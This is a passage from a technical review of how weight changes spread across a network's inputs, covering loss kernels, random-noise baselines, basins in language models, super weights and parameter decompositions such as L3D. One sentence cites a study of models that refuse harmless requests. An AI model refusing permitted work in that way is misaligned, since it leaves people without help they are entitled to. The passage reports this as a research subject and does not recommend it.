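D is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the increases and decreases cancel exactly. A change that lowers the loss by 0.5 on half the tokens and raises it by 0.5 on the other half has D = 1 and an average effect of zero, although it affects every token.

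### Language models

Fort and colleagues also tested one early language model, BERT, fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At first, stiffness was high between examples with the same label and negative between examples with different labels, and both moved towards zero during training. The negative values mean that, early in training, learning from examples with one label made the model worse on examples with other labels.

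Modern language models are harder to study this way because they produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The gradient at one position becomes a table with a row for each token and a column for each weight, and K becomes a table for each pair of positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, considers the direct calculation infeasible at seven billion weights. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the gradient table for one position would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries. The study therefore considers only the first token of the response, on the grounds that it largely determines whether the model refuses.

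Someone who already has a particular perturbation δ doesn't need the full kernel. Automatic differentiation software can compute ∇f(x′) · δ for all the tokens in a single pass, without storing the kernel. The amount of computation then grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of pairs.

The kernel has to stay constant for long enough to be useful. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the kernel stayed relatively stable throughout training on handwritten digits, while the error term gradually changed. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found in 2024 that one input's relative influence on others also stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning. If so, a ranking of likely side effects computed before fine-tuning would still be informative later, even if their predicted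 sizes were wrong.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its first-order approximation. The analysis adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values, which keeps the kernel nearly constant. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to it. The approximation could also be far off on a few rare inputs even when the overall distance is within the bound. The most direct evidence on individual outputs still comes from Dufour and colleagues, who counted flipped tokens, but they tested random directions and not the directions that training takes.

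### From influence functions to the loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, measured which inputs respond together by sampling many perturbed versions of a network. Their method builds on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how the result of training would change if one example counted slightly more. The classical formula for the influence of example i on a quantity φ, such as the loss on a test input, is

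influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. It resembles the tangent kernel, except that H⁻¹ divides each direction by its curvature. Full retraining moves the weights farther along flat directions than a single gradient step would. In the landscape described earlier, with curvatures of 0.2 and 4, a gradient component along the flat axis counts 20 times as much as an equal one along the steep axis. Neural networks have many directions of zero curvature, for which the division has no answer, and their Hessians are too large to compute in full.

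Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian by using a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. The influence is then minus the covariance between φ and ℓᵢ under that distribution. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates this covariance for an ordinary trained network by sampling weights near the trained ones. Adam and colleagues extended the idea from the influence of training examples to all pairs of inputs, whether or not they were in the training data.

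They draw weights w around the trained weights w* with probability

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) × exp(−γ‖w − w*‖² / 2),

where L is the total loss on the training data. The first factor favours weights that still perform well, more strongly as the inverse temperature β rises. The second keeps the samples near w*, and a larger γ means a smaller radius. The loss kernel for inputs z and z′ is then

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

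which is positive if the losses at z and z′ tend to rise and fall together. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two losses gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

This is closely related to the gradient measures. If the samples stay so close to w* that each loss changes linearly, and we leave out the first factor, the covariance is g·g′/γ, where g and g′ are the loss gradients at the two inputs. The correlation is then the cosine that Fort and colleagues used. If we include the first factor, the covariance also depends on the curvature and is approximately g · (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′. This is the influence formula without its minus sign, and the γ term keeps the inverse finite.

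Sampling can also detect connections that loss gradients miss. In the one-weight linear model with w = 1, suppose the outputs at 1 and −1 are both correct. Both loss gradients are then zero, so stiffness can't detect the connection between the inputs. But both losses equal (w − 1)²/2, so their correlation across samples is 1. In the two-unit ReLU model, the losses are (w₁ − 1)²/2 and (w₂ + 1)²/2, so independent draws of w₁ and w₂ give a covariance of zero. This assumes that neither weight changes sign. With a standard deviation of 0.1, w₁ almost never changes sign. With a standard deviation of 1, it is negative in 16% of draws, and in those draws it also affects the loss at −1.

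To obtain the samples, Adam and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles training with added noise. Each step updates the weights by

w ← w − (ε/2) [β∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise,

where ε is the step size, a small batch of data supplies an estimate of ∇L, and the noise is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each weight. Several runs start from the trained weights, and the researchers discard the early steps of each. At every later step, they record the loss on each input they want to compare, and the covariances follow from these records.

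### Testing the loss kernel

Theory gives a clear prediction when the losses for one task depend only on a group of weights A, and those for another task only on a separate group B. The total loss is then the sum of a part for A and a part for B, so each factor in p(w) is a product of a part for A and a part for B. Draws of A and B are therefore independent, and the covariance between inputs from different tasks is zero.

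Adam and colleagues tested this on a small two-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models. They trained it to perfect accuracy on addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, and computed the loss kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger. On a map that places correlated inputs close together, addition and division formed separate clusters, and divisions of zero formed a small third cluster. A single axis based on how much the loss on each input rose under sampling separated the tasks with an AUC of 0.931, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

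The result agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the network uses separate weights for the two tasks. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the network's internal mechanisms well enough to check. They also gave each task its own set of tokens, which guaranteed that the tasks used separate weights to represent the input numbers. This makes it an easier case than an ordinary language model, where tasks share a vocabulary.

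Their larger test used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They computed correlations among 10,000 validation images, using 15 sampling runs with 500 draws each, which took three hours on four A100 processors. The images most correlated with a given image often shared its texture, colour, shape or subject. On the map, animals separated from objects, and dogs, birds and insects formed separate regions. To measure this grouping, Adam and colleagues took the 30 nearest neighbours of each image, excluding those with the same label, and checked how often they belonged to the same branch of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The neighbours shared a branch more often than expected by chance, most clearly at intermediate levels.

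They excluded images with the same label because noise in the final layer's weights raises or lowers the score for a whole class, so losses on those images move together even if the network processes them quite differently. Ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels perfectly. Other methods have the same problem. The correlation is spurious for someone studying how a network represents images, but it is real for predicting side effects, because changing those weights does affect the whole class.

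Correlated losses show that two inputs are sensitive to the same weight changes, but not that the network uses the same mechanism for both. Adam and colleagues recommend using the kernel to generate hypotheses for more targeted experiments. The kernel also averages over many random perturbations, so it cannot predict the effect of changing the weights in one chosen direction. Adam and colleagues did not test whether deliberately changing the output for one image would affect the images most correlated with it.

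The diagonal of the kernel, K(z, z), is the variance of the loss on one input and measures how fragile that input is under perturbation. Adam and colleagues trained Inception-v1 with 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images, which it could fit only by memorising them. The average variance was 2.138 for mislabelled images and 1.112 for the rest, and ranking images by variance identified the mislabelled ones with an AUC of 0.958. Many different weight changes are likely to disturb memorised examples, so a reference set without them could make a change look narrower than it is.

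### How the sampling settings affect the result

Which inputs appear related depends on how far the samples spread. In the ImageNet experiment, when γ was low and the radius therefore large, neighbours tended to match in colour. As Adam and colleagues raised γ, colour matches declined and neighbours were more often related in meaning. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500. Both groupings may be correct for weight changes of the corresponding size, so the radius should match the size of the intended change.

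Researchers are applying this kind of sampling to language models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a related covariance, called a susceptibility, to connect individual next-token predictions with components of a model. The sampling settings can be badly wrong at this scale, as *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) shows by checking its own runs. In a typical step, the noise was about 100,000 times as large as the contribution of the loss gradient, and the pull towards the trained weights was even weaker than the gradient's contribution. The median displacement by the end of a run was 4.76 times the typical size of the weights. In the full model at its final checkpoint, the loss rose from 1.379 to an average of 10.562 nats, close to the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give.

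Samples like these come from a nearly destroyed model, so we can learn little from their correlations about small changes to a working one. Much stronger localisation reduced the median displacement to 0.078 times the typical weight size. Anyone using a loss kernel should therefore report the average loss of the sampled networks, the loss of the original network, and how far the weights moved.

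## Setting a baseline with random weight changes

A loss kernel uses random weight changes to show which inputs respond together. Random changes also provide a baseline for judging a chosen change. If the chosen change leaves 99% of the reference set unaffected, its direction may be narrow, or the change may just be too small to affect much. Comparing it with random changes of the same size helps distinguish these two explanations.

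The size of a change is its length (or norm), the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. Suppose a model has 100 weights and 100 groups of inputs, and the output for each group equals one of the weights. A targeted change moves only the first weight, while a random change of the same length moves all 100, each by about a tenth of that length. With a tolerance of 0.2, the two changes compare as follows.

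| Length | Groups affected by the targeted change | Typical movement per group, random change | Groups affected by the random change, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 32 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 62 |

At length 0.5, the random change looks narrower than the targeted one because it has almost no effect on any group. It therefore helps to compare the changes at several lengths and at equal effect on the first group. A random change typically needs a length of 10 to move the first group by about 1, and at that length it affects about 84 of the 100 groups.

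To make a random change, one draws a number from a normal distribution for every weight and rescales the result to the required length. Noise with standard deviation s on each of n weights has a length of about s√n. To match an edit of length 1 to a model with seven billion weights, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.000012 per weight. In the bf16 format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so rounding would erase noise this small on a weight of that size and make the baseline appear to have little effect. Keeping the perturbed weights in 32-bit precision avoids this.

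One random change isn't enough, since it could be unusual. If an edit were no different from a random change, it would have a one in 20 chance of affecting fewer off-target inputs than every one of 19 random changes. If the edit changes only one layer, the random changes should be limited to that layer too, because some layers are more sensitive than others.

### Why random directions do so little damage

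In n dimensions, a random direction has about 1/√n of its length along any fixed direction, or 0.000012 for seven billion weights. The output on an input x changes fastest along its gradient, so a small random change to the weights moves it about 0.000012 times as much as an equally long change along the gradient. Noise of standard deviation s per weight moves the output by about s times the length of the gradient, or s√K(x, x), where K is the tangent kernel. Random noise therefore affects the output on every input with a non-zero gradient, but only weakly.

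A similar calculation works for the loss. Near a minimum, where the loss is approximately quadratic, a change of length r along a direction with curvature c raises it by cr²/2. Averaged over random directions, c is the mean of the curvatures along the Hessian's principal axes. The worst direction has the largest of these curvatures, so

damage in the worst direction / average damage in a random direction = largest curvature / mean curvature.

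In the two-weight landscape with curvatures of 0.2 and 4, the mean curvature is 2.1 and the ratio of the largest curvature to the mean is 1.9. If we add 98 weights with zero curvature, the mean drops to 0.042 and the ratio rises to 95. Because damage grows with the square of a change's length, a random change then has to be almost ten times as long as a change in the most damaging direction to do the same damage. If no curvature is negative, the ratio can be anything up to n, the number of weights.

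The curvatures also determine how much the damage varies between random directions. Let k be the effective number of curvatures, calculated like the effective number of affected inputs. The standard deviation of the damage is then about √(2/k) times its mean. With k = 5,000, this is 2%, so a single direction represents the others well. In the 100-weight landscape, k is 1.1 and the variation is 135%. All these curvatures belong to the average loss, so they can be small in directions that matter to only a few inputs.

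In older experiments on small vision models, random weight changes did less harm than changes in chosen directions. In *Layer-Wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) took pairs of trained vision transformers and moved one layer's weights at a time from one model towards the other. Random changes of the same length to the same layer did much less harm. In ResNet18, an image classifier, replacing some layers with the other model's raised the loss, but random changes did not, even at the full distance between the two models.

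The baseline also depends on the space the random direction is drawn from. Adilova and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits and saved their weights after every pass through the data. Noise limited to combinations of these saved weights did less damage than noise perpendicular to all of them. The most damaging direction they tested ran from one trained network towards the average of the two.

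### Basins in large language models

Language models can tolerate a surprising amount of random noise in their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation α to each weight of instruction-tuned models. They then measured the models' scores on MMLU, GSM8K (maths problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and AdvBench (harmful requests that the model should refuse). The programming scores for Qwen2.5-7B are below, with the length of each weight change calculated for seven billion weights.

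| Noise per weight, α | Length | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 84 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 167 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 251 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 335 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 418 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the region of stable scores a basin. They report that the maths and MMLU scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to α = 0.0015, and that the safety score stayed at 1 up to 0.001. The programming score fits the term less well, since it fell by 0.14 before the collapse between 0.004 and 0.006. In a different model of the same size, Dufour and colleagues found that first-order predictions missed most token changes in this range, so gradients at the original weights might be of little use for predicting the collapse.

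A model's outputs can change while its score stays the same. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihoods instead of right and wrong answers, the basin disappeared and the curve was smooth. Inside the basin, the models often worded their responses differently but still reached the correct answer. With noise of 0.01, for example, Qwen2.5-7B kept refusing to help someone hack a government database, but phrased the refusal differently each time. The same perturbation can therefore be broad if we count changed tokens but narrow if we count changed verdicts.

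A baseline measured on one model can't be reused for another, because tolerance to noise varies with model size and training. The basins grew with model size. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-weight version tolerated nearly twice as much noise per weight as the 7-billion one. For a given amount of noise per weight, the length of the whole change grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the larger model's basin was about four times as wide when measured by length. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights at every step. Adding noise of 0.035 after training raised its loss from 3.11 to 3.52, while the same noise raised the loss of an ordinarily trained model from 3.05 to 7.41.

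Within one model, the width of the basin depended on the capability. Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a wide basin for basic language abilities and that later training adds narrower ones for programming, maths and safety. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the basin for programming was narrower than the one for basic ability, while the basin for safety was about as wide. Safety was much more fragile than basic ability in a Mistral model with eight billion weights. Chen and colleagues measured these widths but partly inferred how the basins arose, because their benchmark comparisons used only models that had already been through both stages of training.

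Chen and colleagues found that different random directions gave nearly identical curves, so they plotted only one per model. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at noise of 0.01. But the paper gives inconsistent widths for the safety basin, from 0.001 to 0.03, so the programming scores are a more reliable guide to scale. Sampling also can't rule out rare directions that are far more harmful.

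Some directions do more damage than a random one of the same length. Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the most damaging direction and rescaled it to the length of a random one. Every benchmark reached its worst value at the smallest weight change they plotted, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on how much worse this direction is. Fine-tuning directions generally fall between the random and worst cases.

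They also argue that random noise gives an upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is at least meant to improve the model. Their own figures contradict this when the two weight changes have equal length. In the GPT-2 model with ordinary training, further training on web text raised the loss on the original data from 3.05 to 8.53, a larger increase than noise a hundred times as long caused.

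### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also adapt a theorem that limits the damage in every direction, including the worst. Let S be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and let S̄(W) be its average after adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. For any change δ,

|S̄(W + δ) − S̄(W)| ≤ ‖δ‖ / (√(2π) σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. The noise turns each set of weights into a cloud of nearby models. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds around W and W + δ overlap almost completely, and the average scores can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the clouds. That distance depends only on ‖δ‖ and σ, so the direction of δ and the shape of the loss landscape are irrelevant.

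The guarantee covers only very small changes. For σ = 0.003, the bound allows the score to fall from 1 to 0 once the change reaches a length of 0.0075. Random noise with the same σ has a length of 251, about 33,000 times as great. The ratio is √n / √(2π), which comes from the same arithmetic that makes a random direction nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. A tighter version of the theorem uses the starting score. If the average score is 0.9, it stays above 0.61 after any change of length 0.003. Even the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights by 0.071, far outside this range.

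The theorem also applies only to the noise-averaged score. To benefit from it, someone would have to add fresh noise to the weights when using the model. Without noise, the model's score could still fall to zero at W + δ, even if most models with nearby weights worked well. The theorem doesn't limit how many individual answers change, either.

### Do random changes produce specialists?

Gan and Isola (2026) report in *Neural Thickets* that random changes to large models often improve them. They added random noise of 0.005 per weight and measured how often this raised a benchmark score by at least a chosen margin. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this happened more often as size increased. At the same noise level, Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B lost about half of its programming score, so whether random noise helps or harms may depend heavily on the benchmark.

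For the present question, their more important claim is that the helpful perturbations are specialists, which improve one task and harm others. They applied 500 random perturbations and tested each on seven tasks: the Countdown number puzzle, three sets of maths problems, programming, story writing and chemistry. For every task, they converted the scores to percentile ranks among the 500 perturbed models and then calculated

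D = 1 − average correlation between the ranks on two different tasks.

Gan and Isola call D the spectral discordance. It is 0 if the perturbed models rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if their rankings on different tasks are unrelated on average. With seven tasks, it can reach 7/6, when models that rank well on some tasks tend to rank badly on others. D rose with model size, which they interpret as growing specialisation.

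D doesn't directly measure harm to other tasks. A value near 1 means that success on one task does little to predict success on another, whereas a systematic trade-off would raise D above 1. Percentile ranks compare the perturbed models only with each other, so a model that ranks low on chemistry may still be better at chemistry than the original model.

Measurement noise could also raise D. Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8, but half of the variation in each measured score comes from the limited number of test questions. The measured correlation would then be about 0.4, and D would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. If larger models have wider basins, the real differences between their perturbed copies may be smaller. Noise would then make up more of the measured variation, and D would rise with model size even without specialists. Repeating the calculation on separate halves of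 each test would show how much of D comes from noise.

A much smaller experiment by Gan and Isola somewhat supports the idea that varied training creates varied neighbours. They trained a network to continue curves, then made 1,000 perturbed copies of it. When the training data included several kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines, the copies continued a test line in many different ways. When the network was trained on straight lines alone, it was already nearly perfect and perturbation couldn't improve it. Small perturbations to an untrained network barely changed the shape of its output.

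Gan and Isola also devised the voting method that Dufour and colleagues applied to OLMo. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K to 86.7%. Correcting the answer format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of that score, and solving problems that the original model had got wrong accounted for 12.3. A change in answer format probably affects nearly every question in a benchmark, so a weight change that Gan and Isola call a task specialist may still affect many of that task's inputs.

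### Similar gains without changing the weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains from voting, then tested whether the gains required changes throughout the network. Perturbing any single block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct clearly improved its Countdown score, and later blocks worked best. The researchers then left all the weights unchanged and instead gave each copy of the model a fixed list of random numbers, one per vocabulary token, to add to its raw scores (logits) at every position of every input.

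Giving copies of a model random preferences for certain tokens, kept the same on every input, raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of copies with perturbed weights reached 74.7%. In a test with 5,000 copies per method, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was significantly better on three. A token preference that applies to every input is a very broad change, so the gains don't require nearby weights specialized for a particular task.

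Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection of the best copies and voting. For strong models, varied answers and voting were often enough. When the unmodified OLMo model sampled many answers to each MATH-500 problem and took the most common one, it scored 77.7%. Selection mattered more for weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at most 34.3% with sampling and voting, but 37.4% with perturbed weights.

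Their results on the chemistry task show that an apparent specialist can be misleading. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the selected copies with perturbed weights scored 24.9%, while voting without selection never exceeded 6.9%. But the selected copies answered 76% of the questions with the most common type of reaction, and always giving that answer would have scored 31.9%. Selection had mostly found copies that gave a valid label more consistently.

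Dufour and colleagues accept that the gains are real and say their results do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. The largest model in their language experiments had seven billion weights, so they leave open whether larger models contain experts that can't be imitated by changing the logits.

### Retesting the selected perturbations

Choosing the best of many perturbations exaggerates their quality. Suppose 300 perturbed models each have an independent 50% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 32 questions, the best 20 will score about 17 percentage points above average through luck alone. Retesting them on new questions removes this advantage.

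Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, used this design on 18 language models. For each noise size, they drew 300 perturbations, scored them on 32 items and retested the best 20 on 64 others. A perturbed model counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 0.10 on the new items. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the retested perturbations qualified. The share ranged from 87% in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B to 3% or less in ten models.

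They then tried nine other behaviours, including answering in French, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. Only 1.3% of the retested perturbations were experts, and these came from 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Some models therefore do have helpful perturbations, but success on school maths doesn't carry over to every behaviour.

Gröger and colleagues present this as an explanation of Neural Thickets, not a refutation. They found that adding one learned vector to each layer's activations, the same for every input, worked as well as a standard fine-tuning method on 17 tasks. They think the model already has the ability, and a random perturbation succeeds when it happens to push the activations into a region where the model uses that ability. They measured the width of these regions by scaling and rotating the learned vectors. The random search found no experts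 for the narrowest quarter of regions, but found at least one in 17% of cases for the widest quarter.

The activation changes caused by the experts and by the learned vectors were moderately similar. Across 328 GSM8K experts, the typical cosine between them was 0.23, so most of an expert's effect lay in other directions. Still, applying the same learned vectors to every input worked, which suggests that improving at a task often involves a change applied to all of its inputs, not separate corrections to individual answers.

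### Single weights that affect nearly every input

A model can keep working after noise is added to seven billion weights but fail after one particular weight is removed. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to roughly the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights instead lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. This comparison is a suitable baseline because it shows that the damage depends on which weight is removed, not only on its size.

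The critical weight lies in an early layer, where it helps produce an extremely large activation that later layers carry forward. Because this activation appears regardless of the prompt, removing the weight affects almost all inputs. Restoring the activation by hand recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Yu and colleagues found such weights by running the model on a single prompt and looking for the spike in activation.

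The number of weights that change therefore can't be used to infer how many inputs are affected. Setting the critical weight to zero is also a short change. Even if the weight were 2.5, the change would be only a hundredth as long as the noise that left Qwen2.5-7B with a programming score of 0.80. If a model with seven billion weights had one critical weight, removing 1,000 weights at random, one at a time, would have only about a one in seven million chance of finding it.

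## Finding directions in weight space that matter to few inputs

Random changes to the weights slightly affect almost every input, and removing a critical weight disrupts almost every input. Finding a change that strongly affects a few inputs and spares the rest takes a deliberate search. The methods for doing this are based on the hypothesis that each input uses only part of a network's weights, which means that many directions have no effect on that input although they matter to others.

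*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways weights can go unused on an input. A ReLU may be off for that input, as the first unit of the two-unit model is for negative inputs, or part of a weight matrix may respond only to a pattern of activations that the input doesn't produce. Chrisman and colleagues add that if some directions are flat for the whole training set, even more are probably flat for a subset, because a subset constrains the weights less.

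If the list of inputs is short, it is easy to find a direction that affects only one of them. Suppose a model has a million weights and a reference set has 1,000 inputs whose gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. For any one of these inputs, there is a direction along which its output has a slope of 1 and the other 999 outputs have a slope of 0. But that direction is fitted to this list and may well affect an input outside it. It is more useful to search for a limited collection of directions that recur across many inputs, where each input depends on only a few of them.

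### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman and colleagues propose Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which learns such a collection from gradients. For each input x, L3D measures the divergence D between the network's output and a reference output y. For y, they use the network's output on another randomly chosen input. If y were the output on x itself, D would be at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. They also considered a uniform reference, which favours directions that push outputs unusually high or low, and the average of all outputs, which may not resemble any real output. All three gave reasonable results in early, informal trials.

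The next step is to calculate g, the gradient of D with respect to the weights. If the network has one output and D is half the squared difference, g is (f(x) − y)∇f(x), the gradient of the output multiplied by its distance from the reference. L3D then compresses g and tries to rebuild it:

scores = V_in g

ĝ = V_out × (scores, with all but the largest set to zero)

error = ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖

The encoder V_in turns the gradient into one score per component. Each component is a direction in weight space, stored as a column of the decoder V_out. The method keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, and V_out turns them back into a gradient. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the error in this reconstructed gradient and rescales each component to length 1. Chrisman and colleagues kept the largest 10% of scores across a whole batch of inputs, so one input could use more components than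 another.

The two-unit model shows why this favours narrow directions. At x = 1 with a reference of 0.5, the gradient is (0.5, 0). At x = −2 with a reference of 1, it is (0, −2). With the components (1, 0) and (0, 1), one score per input is enough to rebuild each gradient exactly. The diagonal components (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) cover the same space, but rebuilding either gradient exactly takes both, and keeping only one leaves an error of 71%. Training therefore moves away from the diagonal directions, which matter to every input, and towards directions that matter only to positive or only to negative inputs.

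L3D limits its components to low rank because unrestricted components, each with as many entries as the weights it covers, would take too much memory. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so storing a 768 × 768 matrix of rank one takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A rank-three matrix is the sum of three such products. Chrisman and colleagues expect the limit to reduce accuracy only slightly, because a computation that matters to few inputs should involve few features.

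An impact score identifies which inputs a component matters to. It is the absolute value of the component's encoder score, averaged over several reference outputs. A direct test of a component is to move the weights along it and measure how far each output changes.

### Results on toy models

Chrisman and colleagues built four toy models in which they knew what the components should be, then applied L3D to parts of two real models. The error is the share of the gradient's length that the kept components do not reproduce.

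| Network | Task | Components | Error | Weights perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition model | Reproduce 5 features through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% | Yes |
| Shared-weight model | Output mixtures of 10 features | 10 | 6.4% | No |
| Grouped model | Output mixtures of 30 features in 6 groups | 8 | Plotted only | No |
| Squaring model | Square each of 5 numbers | 5 | 32% | Yes |
| TinyStories-8M, one attention block | Predict the next token of a children's story | 100 | 40% | No |
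| MobileNet-v3-small, one block | Classify images | 100 | 23% | No |

In the superposition model, each component matched one feature, and its encoding direction was nearly parallel to the model's own. In the shared-weight model, each output mixes the input features in fixed proportions, and Chrisman and colleagues recovered those proportions from the components with an r² of 0.92. In the grouped model, where features within a group always appear together, L3D found the groups and left two of its eight components unused. In the squaring model, L3D had five components and kept 10% of the scores, which allowed only half a component per input on average and probably explains much of the 32% error. With three components, L3D still found directions for single features, but for only three of the five.

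They then drew 1,000 inputs for the superposition model, moved the weights a small step along each component and recorded how far every output moved. The output for the matching feature moved most. A step along the first component mainly affected inputs containing the first feature and slightly affected inputs whose features interfere with it. Small steps had a similar result in the squaring model, but large enough steps also affected other inputs. Chrisman and colleagues didn't compare the steps with random changes of the same length, so the plots show that the components are selective but not how much more selective they are than random directions.

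### Interference between components

The superposition model has to store five features in two hidden units, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. A weight change that raises the output for feature 1 by 0.1 when feature 1 is present then also raises it by 0.031 when only feature 2 is present, unless the ReLU keeps that output at zero. Chrisman and colleagues also attribute the 19% reconstruction error to interference between features that appear in the same input.

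Components can also interfere because they share weights. Suppose one group of inputs has gradients along (1, 0) and another has gradients along (0.6, 0.8). If L3D uses these two directions as its components, it can rebuild every gradient from a single component, so each group appears to use only its own. But a step of length d along the second component moves the first group's outputs by 0.6d, because the two directions overlap. A step of the same length along (0, 1) would still move the second group's outputs by 0.8d without changing the first group's. So the direction that best describes what a group of inputs uses isn't necessarily the one that affects the fewest other inputs when the weights change along it.

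The impact score can miss this kind of interference because it depends on the encoder, whereas the perturbation follows the decoder's direction. The encoder can learn to score the second component zero on the first group. Anyone who plans to move the weights should therefore check the slope of the output along the component itself.

The squaring model gives some evidence that interference can be small in practice. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along two components at once, the matching outputs changed mostly independently. They designed two other toy models around shared weights, but report no perturbation tests on them.

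### Components of a language model and an image classifier

For TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, Chrisman and colleagues learned 100 components from 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. They listed the texts with the highest impact scores for each component. For one component, all the top texts ended in "Thank", where the next word is "you". The top texts for another included both "looked at each", where the next word is "other", and "shook his", where the next word is "head". They judged that most of the 100 components corresponded to something a person could recognise.

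The paper highlights ten favourite components and gives the share of inputs on which each was among the top 10% of scores. The shares ranged from 2.3%, for the "Thank" component, to 41.1%, for a component whose top texts were mostly about playing with friends. Keeping the top 10% of scores makes the average share over all 100 components 10% for any model, so the average doesn't show how narrow the components are and only the spread around it is a finding.

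MobileNet-v3-small had a lower reconstruction error than the language model, but 40% of its components went unused and many of the rest were harder to interpret. Some responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee interpretable components.

The evidence that a step along an L3D component affects few inputs comes only from toy models, because Chrisman and colleagues did not change the weights of either real model.

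### Removing components

Another way to test whether an input needs a component is to remove the component. This requires components that add up to the network's weights, so that subtracting one leaves the rest of the network. L3D's components are directions of length 1 that don't add up to the weights, so there is no natural amount to subtract to turn one off.

Braun and colleagues took the removal approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their attribution-based method uses gradients to rank the components on each input, keeps the highest-ranked ones and trains the decomposition until these alone reproduce the network's output. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which need less memory. It also trains a second network to predict which pieces the original network needs for each input, and tests the predictions by removing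 random amounts of the others.

Bushnaq and colleagues extended this into adversarial parameter decomposition and applied it to a whole language model. Each of their rank-one components has a reading direction v and a writing direction u. If a is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix, the component contributes u(v·a), so it adds nothing when a is perpendicular to v. The components and a remainder sum exactly to the weight matrix, and training keeps the remainder small.

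The second network gives each component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A value of 1 means that the output needs the component there, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each component by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays whole. A component with g = 0 can stay, disappear or shrink by any amount, and the output should be nearly the same for every combination of such choices.

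Removing all the unimportant components together is a weaker test. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test. A decomposition that works as a lookup table would also pass the weaker test. It would have a separate made-up component to reproduce the output for each training input, and only one of these would stay in place at a time, so the table would match every output without using anything the original network does. The stricter test can leave other inputs' components switched on, which would ruin the table's outputs.

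### Searching for the worst combination

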